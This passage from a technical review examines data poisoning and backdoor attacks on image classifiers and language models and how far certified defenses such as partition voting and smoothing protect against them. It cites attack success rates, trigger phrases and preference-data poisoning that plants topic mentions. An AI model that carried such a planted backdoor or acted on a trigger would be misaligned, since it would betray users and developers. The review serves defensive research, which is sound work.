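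In Hu and colleagues' tests, larger models were easier to attack. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) found the reverse for attacks with a different goal, making a model prefer one named entity to another without a trigger. In a model with 65 million parameters, poisoning 0.1% of the tokens raised the preference from 55% to 74%. About 40% of such effects remained in this model after clean fine-tuning, compared with less than 15% in models ten to twenty times as large.

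*Homeopathic Learning* (2026) goes further than the claim that attacks need a constant number of poisoned examples. It reports that diluting poisoned fine-tuning data with clean data can strengthen the poison's effect. One experiment mixed 500 poisoned examples with 100,000 clean ones. The effect depends on the kind of clean data used. The planted behavior, answering in German, appeared when the clean examples were sequences of numbers and vanished when general instructions replaced all of them.

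The number of poisoned examples an attack needs does not stay nearly constant for every kind of damage. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much poison worsens a language model's predictions on ordinary text. The damage grew as a power of the poisoned share of the data, with an exponent that varied with model size and training length. An attacker who wants to degrade a model in general must therefore add more poison as the dataset grows, while one who wants a backdoor may not have to.

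### Two gaps, only one of which measures looseness

A defender can use these numbers to check whether the guarantee covers the attacks that are known to work. Measuring how loose the certificate is requires attacking the defended ensemble, because the number of poisoned examples that defeats an undefended model doesn't show how many defeat the ensemble. Suppose a certificate covers four modified photographs and an ordinary model falls to 32. The ensemble might fall to five, which would make the certificate exact and the defense itself fragile, or it might withstand 500, which would make the certificate very loose.

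Wang and Feizi did this with the same two triggers. The table shows the share of patched test photographs that were classified as the target class.

| Poisoned photographs | Large square, one model | Large square, 16 partitions | One pixel, one model | One pixel, 16 partitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 70.3% | 22.5% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| 64 | 85.2% | 56.7% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| 128 | 95.0% | 83.5% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
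| 384 | 98.3% | 97.3% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| 1,281 | 99.5% | 99.0% | 67.4% | 0.4% |
| 3,843 | 99.8% | 99.6% | 80.9% | 2.1% |

A successful attack gives an upper limit on what the ensemble can withstand. For the 22.5% of photographs that the large square redirected with 32 poisoned examples, the smallest number that would work is above the certified budget, which is at most four, and no higher than 32. For the rest, nobody knows whether a better attack of the same size would have worked. The ensemble withstood one-pixel attacks almost a thousand times larger than the certified budget. That mainly shows that one pixel is a poor trigger, and a certificate has to hold against the best attack.

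Two results from earlier sections, both for label flips, measure the looseness more directly and show that it varies widely between defenses. With ten partitions, DPA's formula can never certify more than five flips, but Mohgaonkar and colleagues' exact calculation for infinitely wide networks gave a median of 219. For Rosenfeld and colleagues' smoothed classifier, accuracy under attack on ones and sevens was less than ten percentage points above the certified accuracy.

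### Where the looseness comes from

DPA's proof assumes that one poisoned example gives an attacker full control of a base model. This greatly overstates the attacker's power on ImageNet, where each of the 16 models trains on about 80,000 photographs. If 32 poisoned photographs are split among the partitions at random, about 14 of the 16 receive at least one. If one had been enough to control a model, the attack would have succeeded almost every time instead of 22.5% of the time. On MNIST with 3,000 partitions, each base model has only 20 training images, so a single poisoned one may well change its vote, and the proof should be much tighter.

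The proof also assumes that the attacker can choose which partition each poisoned example lands in. In the earlier vote of 33 for truck, 9 for car and 8 for other classes, 12 well-placed examples erase truck's lead, again assuming that each one controls a whole model. Twelve randomly placed examples reach only about seven of the truck models, because some land in the same partition and others in partitions that already favor car. Erasing the lead with random placement takes about 20 examples on average. An attacker who knows the hash function can choose where each example lands, so a defender shouldn't rely on this difference.

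Finally, certified accuracy is calculated as if the attacker could use the full budget to poison the training set differently for each test input. This may matter little for backdoors, since the same poisoned images work on every input that carries the trigger. Even for triggerless attacks, the collective certificates of Chen and colleagues, which assume one poisoned training set for all test inputs, raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by only about four percentage points.

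### Why splitting the data weakens an attack

When a poisoned dataset is split, each partition has about the same share of poisoned examples as the whole, so if 0.01% of ImageNet is poisoned, about 0.01% of each partition is too. If an attack's success depended only on this share, each base model would be as easy to attack as a single model trained on the whole dataset, and the vote would offer no protection beyond the certified radius.

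Wang and Feizi attribute the extra protection to what they call poisoning overfitting, in which an attack becomes less successful as the training set shrinks, even if the poisoned share stays the same. A model that sees only two patched photographs can memorize them without learning that the patch means the target class. It then fits its training data perfectly but ignores the patch on new photographs.

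In their experiments, an attacker facing three partitions had to poison about three times as many photographs to reach a similar success rate. With the one-pixel trigger, 1,281 poisoned photographs gave a success rate of 67% against a single model. With three partitions, 3,843 poisoned photographs, or 1,281 per model, gave a rate of 75%. This is what one would expect if an attack needs a nearly constant number of poisoned examples to succeed against a model, as Souly and colleagues found for language models.

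The large square was harder to stop. Dividing 128 poisoned photographs among 16 partitions left each model with only eight, but the attack succeeded 83.5% of the time. Models with less clean data evidently learned this trigger from fewer examples. To reach a 70% success rate, the attacker needed roughly three times as many poisoned photographs as against a single model, not 16 times as many.

### Are the certificates too small to matter?

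One reading of the evidence is that the guarantees are irrelevant. On ImageNet, DPA reduces a model's accuracy by almost two-thirds to certify it against at most four modified photographs, and 128 are enough to defeat it. An attacker who can alter 40,000 images for $60 can far exceed both numbers.

On the other reading, a certificate is a minimum guarantee, and the defense does better in practice. The ImageNet results support this for small attacks and weak triggers. Wang and Feizi also cite a benchmark in which DPA and Finite Aggregation did fairly well against several published attacks, including some that keep the correct labels. But Wang and Feizi's own attacks used random photographs and a fixed patch, and were not adapted to the ensemble. They argue that such attacks are strong against a defense that does no filtering, and they leave attacks that avoid poisoning overfitting to future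 work. Hong and colleagues likewise tested their denoising defense with published attacks. Of the tests described here, only Rosenfeld and colleagues' targeted the certified defense itself, and they found little protection beyond what the proof guarantees.

Any resistance a defense shows beyond its certified radius is therefore no more guaranteed than an ordinary filter's, and lasts until someone designs an attack around it. Koh and colleagues broke five filters this way. Newer filters are not obviously stronger. In *Phantom Transfer* (2026), paraphrasing the fine-tuning data worked best of the cleaning methods tested, but it reduced an attack's average success rate only from 56% to 36%.

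Whether a certified budget is large enough depends on who can write to the training set. A median radius of 20 examples doesn't help against someone who can post thousands of pages, but it could be enough for a company that buys fine-tuning data from many contractors, if none of them supplies more than 20 examples and they don't work together.

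## What can be certified for language models, and why not their pretraining?

Most certificates for language models take the pretrained model as given and cover only the data used to adapt it to a task. A company that buys fine-tuning data is usually in the same position, because it starts from a model that somebody else pretrained on a huge collection of text. Even with this narrower scope, text is harder to handle than images, because a trigger can be a phrase of any length and the output can be a whole paragraph instead of one class.

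### Splitting sentences instead of datasets

DPA works poorly against backdoors in text classifiers, because these attacks usually poison many examples. The HSOL dataset, for instance, has 5,823 short training texts labeled toxic or normal. Poisoning 1% of them means altering 58 texts, so DPA needs at least 116 partitions, which leaves each classifier very little to learn from, at most about 50 texts.

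*TextGuard* (Pei, Jia and colleagues, 2023) divides the words of each text instead. A hash function assigns every word to one of m groups. Each training text becomes m shorter texts, one per group, all with the original label, and each base model learns from one group. The defender splits a test text the same way, and the models vote on its label.

Suppose there are three groups, the attacker's trigger is the word "actually", and a poisoned review reads "the film is actually full of charm". If the hash puts "the", "actually" and "of" in one group, only that group's model receives the trigger, however many reviews the attacker poisons. Hammoudeh and Lowd's feature partitioning uses the same idea, but a trigger that changes position can defeat it. Here the hash depends on the word itself, so "actually" goes to the same group wherever it appears. Each model also receives its words in a fixed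 order, so the attacker gains nothing by rearranging a sentence.

The certificate uses DPA's formula but counts trigger words instead of training examples. If seven models all agree, no trigger made from up to three different words can change the prediction.

The guarantee is weaker when the attacker also changes labels, because every group then receives the wrong labels. Pei and colleagues compare the prediction with that of an ensemble trained on the wrong labels but without the trigger, so their proof covers the trigger but not the mislabeling. To measure certified accuracy, they mislabeled texts at random, and an attacker who chose the texts carefully might do more damage.

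The table gives certified accuracy against a one-word trigger when the attacker also mislabels the poisoned texts. TextGuard used three groups.

| Task | Average words per text | DPA, 1% poisoned | TextGuard, 1% poisoned | TextGuard, 10% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 19 | 0% | 39.0% | 36.2% |
| Toxic language (HSOL) | 14 | 12.4% | 62.3% | 60.1% |
| News topics (AG's News) | 38 | 0% | 75.9% | 75.0% |

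Defending against longer triggers requires more groups, which leaves each model with fewer words. With seven groups on HSOL and no mislabeling, accuracy was 82.9% without a trigger, compared with about 95% for an ordinary classifier. Certified accuracy was 64.2% against one trigger word, 40.0% against two and 15.3% against three. One published attack inserts the sentence "I watch this 3D movie". In the worst case, its five words fall into five different groups, so the defender needs at least 11 groups, and each model would get little more than one word of an average HSOL text.

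Splitting also separates "not" from "bad", and Pei and colleagues expect the method to suit question answering less well than classification. Their more accurate version splits up only suspicious words and shows every model the complete test text. It classified 89.3% of film reviews correctly after training on clean data, but it has no certificate. When an attacker chose three trigger words from three different groups, the attack's success rate against this version on HSOL rose from 9.7% to 23.2%.

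*CROWD* (Sun, Sen and Ruan, 2024) uses randomized smoothing instead. It replaces words in the training and test texts with random synonyms and predicts the most common outcome. Its reported certified accuracies range from 65.5% to 89.3% on three classification tasks under four attacks. But two of the attacks insert meaningless tokens or a whole sentence. Swapping synonyms never adds or removes a word, so a noisy version of the clean text can't match a noisy version of the triggered text. This makes it hard to see how the theorem covers these attacks.

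### Why a certificate for one word is not enough

A chatbot writes one token at a time, and each choice depends on everything it has written so far. DPA can certify a single choice by treating each token in the vocabulary as a class. In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Mihnea Ghitu and Matthew Wicker explain why the certificates for successive choices don't hold independently of one another.

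Suppose an ensemble answers "Take two tablets daily", and the votes give the four words radii of 3, 8, 9 and 6. The radius of 8 for "two" assumes that the answer so far is "Take". With four poisoned examples, an attacker might make the answer begin with "Patients". The models would then vote on the second word after a different text, and the radius of 8 doesn't cover those votes.

As with the actions in a recorded game, the whole answer is safe up to the smallest radius, which is 3. Ghitu and Wicker use the term "stability" to mean that no token of the answer changes.

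Stability is often more than a user needs, since a rewording such as "You should take two tablets daily" would be just as good. Ghitu and Wicker therefore define a second property, validity, which means that the attacker cannot induce a particular harmful output. Their example is advice to mix bleach with ammonia, which produces a toxic gas.

### Counting the votes for a harmful word

To certify validity, the defender calculates how many votes the attacker must change to make the harmful token win. The attack that changes the fewest votes moves each one to the harmful token from whichever token is leading at that point. Suppose 20 models choose the word after "mix bleach with", and ties go to the word listed first.

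| Stage of the attack | water | soap | salt | ammonia | Votes changed so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 10 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Water falls level with soap | 6 | 6 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Water and soap each lose one more | 5 | 5 | 3 | 7 | 6 |

The attacker needs three changes to make soap win, so the certificate for stability covers two. After five changes, ammonia can at best tie with soap. The attacker needs six to make ammonia win, so the certificate against "ammonia" covers five.

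Ghitu and Wicker present this as the first method for certifying against targeted attacks, but Wu and colleagues had already used an equivalent count in COPA to list the actions an attacker could cause. The published formula also mistakenly gives the target's final vote count, so the defender has to subtract the votes the target started with. If water had 11 votes and the target, ammonia, had 9, changing one vote would produce a tie, but the formula returns 10.

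For a harmful sentence, the defender supplies its opening words, counts the votes for the next word, and repeats this for every position. Ghitu and Wicker then take the smallest radius across positions, as they do for stability. This is valid but more cautious than necessary. An attacker who wants that exact sentence must make every word in it win, so the largest radius would also be valid.

A larger difficulty is that the guarantee covers only the wording the defender has listed. Ruling out "mix bleach with ammonia" doesn't rule out "combine ammonia and bleach", and no list can include every dangerous phrasing. Validity is easier to apply when a model has only a few possible outputs, such as when it chooses which program to run.

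### Five hundred models that choose tools

Ghitu and Wicker tested such a case with OLMo-2-1B-Instruct, an open model with about a billion parameters. They divided 50,000 examples of requests that require one of 150 software tools into 500 partitions of 100. They then fine-tuned a copy of the model on each partition with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small number of additional ones.

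| Version | Correct tool | Median changes needed to alter the choice | Time per request on one GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, without fine-tuning | 40% | – | 0.3 seconds |
| 500 models, additional weights in all layers | 67% | 249 | 150 seconds |
| 500 models, only the last three layers trained | 54% | 163 | about 25 seconds |

The median of 249 is almost the maximum for 500 models, so the vote was nearly unanimous for at least half of the requests. This median is equal to 0.5% of the training examples. It isn't comparable with the median radii given earlier for images, because it covers wrong choices as well as correct ones. Every tool except the chosen one counted as harmful in this test, so the validity certificate is close to an ordinary stability certificate for the choice of tool. That also makes the result less sensitive to the mistake in the formula, since most of the other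 tools would have had no votes to subtract.

Unlike DPA's base models on CIFAR-10, each copy had already been trained on language and only had to learn to match requests to tools. As with SS-DPA's shared features, the result depends on the shared part being free of poison.

The delay comes from running 500 models one after another. With 500 processors, the answer would take 0.3 seconds again but require the same amount of computation. For longer answers, the models also have to wait for one another after each token.

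Ghitu and Wicker reduce the waiting by letting each model write a phrase of several tokens before the vote. With five-token phrases, checking a harmful answer takes a fifth of the work. But this splits the vote, because "Take two tablets" and "Take 2 tablets" count as different answers. In their tests, phrases late in an answer had larger radii than early ones. They found that many models were giving stock refusals by then, which are easy to certify and of little use to the reader.

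### Certificates for preference tuning

Developers also train chatbots on pairs of answers, one of which people preferred. Ghitu and Wicker split a public dataset of such pairs from Anthropic into 20 partitions and tuned three small models on each. The table gives the results for OLMo-1B. A budget of nine is close to the maximum for 20 models and requires an almost unanimous vote.

| Guarantee | Budget 1 | Budget 3 | Budget 5 | Budget 7 | Budget 9 |
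|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First token cannot change, plain vote | 94.6% | 83.2% | 70.2% | 58.5% | 45.5% |
| First token cannot change, run-off | 100% | 99.6% | 96.3% | 85.5% | 62.0% |
| Average length of the stable opening, plain vote | 6.1 tokens | 2.8 | 1.4 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Average length of the stable opening, run-off | 8.1 tokens | 6.6 | 3.7 | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| Harmful first token ruled out | 100% | 100% | 99.1% | 82.6% | 54.8% |
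| Average tokens before the harmful answer becomes possible | 20.8 | 19.7 | 19.3 | 14.7 | 9.2 |

The first token matters because many attacks on chatbots work by turning "Sorry" into "Sure". The other two models, Gemma2-2B and Qwen1.5-4B, were less stable. At a budget of nine, a plain vote certified the first token for 9.6% of prompts with Gemma2-2B and 22.5% with Qwen1.5-4B. Even against a single poisoned example, the certified part of an answer is only a few words long.

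The last two rows of the table need checking. If the experiments used the formula as printed, the figures are too high whenever the harmful token started with some votes. A result of 100% at a budget of three would then be expected, because a winning token nearly always gets more than three of the 20 votes.

Ghitu and Wicker also calculate a collective guarantee for 100 prompts at a time, for cases where the attack has to succeed more than once, such as when a user asks "Are you sure?" For stability, this added at most about nine percentage points, and nothing at a budget of nine. For validity, it raised the share of protected first tokens at that budget from 54.8% to 99.0%. The validity increase is suspicious because an attacker who controls nine of 20 models controls them on every prompt. One condition in the published optimization problem is the reverse of what the accompanying text describes,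 and it lets the attacker use only models that already vote for the harmful token. If the code has the same error, the calculation treats the attacker as almost powerless.

### An attack far beyond the certified budget

Ghitu and Wicker also poisoned about 10% of the preference pairs so that the question "What do you think?" made the model mention Tesla, Starbucks, Trump or immigration. The strongest attack succeeded 48.9% of the time against a single OLMo-1B model and 5.7% against the ensemble. The ensemble did better than the single model in every combination of model and topic.

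The certificate doesn't explain this protection, because an ensemble of 20 models can be certified against at most about ten changes, and 10% of this dataset is thousands of pairs, spread over all 20 partitions. One likely reason is that each model in the ensemble trained for 250 steps, compared with 5,000 for the single model, and so had less opportunity to learn anything from the data, including the backdoor. The attack also wasn't designed for an ensemble.

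Like DPA's certificate, this one doesn't treat a trigger as a separate attacker capability, so it doesn't compare the model's answers with and without the trigger. For images, a defender would want the two answers to match. But a chatbot is supposed to respond to added text, so any definition of an illegitimate trigger has to distinguish it from an ordinary instruction.

### What it would take to cover 250 documents in pretraining

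If someone had poisoned the original OLMo model with a backdoor before Ghitu and Wicker divided their data, all 500 copies would have inherited it and could all have voted for the attacker's output. Partition voting can protect against this only if the pretraining text itself is divided.

A natural target for a certificate is 250 inserted documents, which were enough to plant a backdoor in every model Souly and colleagues tested. Such a certificate still wouldn't cover every kind of attack. In *Phantom Transfer*, for example, success in fine-tuning depended on the poisoned share of the data rather than the number of poisoned examples.

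A radius of 250 requires at least 500 models, even if they always agree. Souly and colleagues trained their largest model, with 13 billion parameters, on 260 billion tokens. Splitting those tokens among 500 models would give each one 520 million, enough to train about 26 million parameters by the older rule of 20 tokens per parameter. If the attacker modified existing documents instead of inserting new ones, each modified document would count twice, and the defender would need 1,000 models with 13 million parameters each.

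Training computation is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, so training all 500 small models would take about 1/500 of the computation needed for the single large model. Together they have 13 billion parameters, so generating a token would take about as much computation as before. The ensemble would be less capable, though, because no member would have learned more than a model of 26 million parameters can learn from half a billion tokens.

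To keep the large model's ability, the defender would have to train each of the 500 models on its own 260 billion tokens. That would take 130 trillion tokens of text and 500 times the computation, both for training and for every answer.

Both calculations assume that the models vote unanimously. If the winning token leads by only half of the votes, the defender needs 1,000 models, each with half as much data, and the weaker models will agree less often. The 20 models in the preference experiment began as copies of one network, yet only the first six to eight tokens of their output were stable against one poisoned example. Models pretrained separately would have less in common. A better voting rule might reduce the number of models needed, but only by a constant factor if the N/n limit holds for this task.

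Differentially private training avoids dividing the data, but it needs a very strong privacy guarantee. By the basic group-privacy formula, a token with 90% of the probability is guaranteed to stay ahead of a runner-up with 5% after 250 changes to the data only if ε is below about 0.006. Estimating those probabilities also requires pretraining many models. Ma and colleagues' bound on average performance needs only one model. At ε = 0.01 and δ = 0, 250 changes could make a harmful answer at most about 12 times as likely as before, averaged over the noise in training. That might be acceptable for an answer that was extremely unlikely to begin with, but this much noise could leave a language model with very little ability.

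### Why documents are an awkward unit

The arithmetic counts the attacker's 250 documents as 250 separate pages, but on the web one page can be copied many times. If 300 sites copy a poisoned press release, each under its own header, the copies have different content hashes and land in about 226 of the 500 partitions.

Developers normally remove near-duplicates, but doing so before dividing the data can invalidate the proof. If an inserted page causes the filter to discard a genuine page from another partition, one insertion changes the training data of two models. Dividing first and removing duplicates within each partition restores the proof, but leaves most of the scattered copies in place. Anything else the models share raises the same problem. A tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens, usually learns its vocabulary from the whole collection, so an inserted document that altered one entry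 could change all 500 models.

Counting documents also says little about who wrote them. One person with a large website can exceed a budget of 250 in an afternoon.

Rare facts, like the village's founding year, are also hard to protect. A fact that appears in 100 documents ends up in about 91 of the 500 partitions, so its radius can't exceed 45, even if the other models' guesses scatter widely.

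Pretraining is also only the first of several stages, and may be followed by training on examples of how to follow instructions and then on preference pairs. A defender could keep the partitions separate throughout, so that model 17 learns only from the seventeenth part of each dataset. A poisoned example at any stage would then affect only one model, and a single poisoning budget would cover the whole process. But the models could not share a component that learned from untrusted data, such as one that scores answers or writes training examples for all of them, because a few poisoned documents in that component's training data could affect everything it produces.

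### Certifying part of the process

The simplest option is to certify the fine-tuning data and trust the rest, as Ghitu and Wicker do. This suits a company that trusts its model supplier more than its data contractors. The proof holds for any fixed starting model, even one with a backdoor, but in that case it may certify the backdoored answer.

Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, distinguish data poisoning from model poisoning, where the attacker controls training and supplies the finished model. Downloading a model from a stranger exposes the user to both. Later training on clean data may not remove the backdoor, as Hu and colleagues found for agents. A certificate for that later training doesn't show whether the backdoor was removed.

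*Certifying Language Model Robustness with Fuzzed Randomized Smoothing* (2025) addresses backdoors in pretrained models without needing the poisoned pretraining data. The method adds noise to the model's parameters and randomizes the input text, concentrating on passages that a search identifies as vulnerable. It measures changes to the text in edits, such as inserting, deleting or replacing a character or word, which suits text better than the limits used for images. It doesn't certify how many poisoned documents a model can tolerate. The parameter noise can mask only a limited shift in the parameters, and nobody has shown how far a given number of documents can shift those of a large model.

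A developer could also pretrain a shared base on text it has good reason to trust, and use partitions only for the rest. At 20 tokens per parameter, 20 billion trusted tokens would be enough for a base of a billion parameters, the size that Ghitu and Wicker used. The tool experiment suggests that 100 further examples per partition can then be enough for a narrow task. This does not extend to broad knowledge, because a model cannot learn a fact from a partition that lacks it. No proof would cover the base either, so trust in it would depend on how people collected and checked the text.

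A developer could also train a separate module on each supplier's data and attach the modules to a trusted base. If somebody later discovered an attack, the developer could remove that supplier's influence completely by removing its module. But separation alone gives no certificate. If the system sends every medical question to one medical module, whoever poisons that module controls all the medical answers. If it averages the modules' scores, one module with extreme scores can outweigh the others. A guarantee requires several modules that can answer the same question and a rule that limits each module's influence, such as giving each one vote.

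The most promising change may be to count sources instead of documents. If the hash uses a page's web domain, all pages from one site go to one partition, and the radius is a number of sites, however many pages each contains. Federated learning, where many clients train a shared model on data they keep private, offers a precedent. *CRFL* (2021) provides certificates against backdoors in this setting, and its experiments vary the number of attacking clients.

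Withstanding ten hostile sites would take at least 20 partitions. Splitting 260 billion tokens among them would give each model 13 billion, enough for 650 million parameters instead of 26 million. The partitions would be uneven because some sites are enormous, and models that read different sites would agree less often than models that read random samples. The guarantee also assumes that the attacker can't register hundreds of domains or post on sites that publish other people's text. For a platform with millions of users, it probably makes sense to partition by account, and the guarantee then depends on how hard it is to open a new one.
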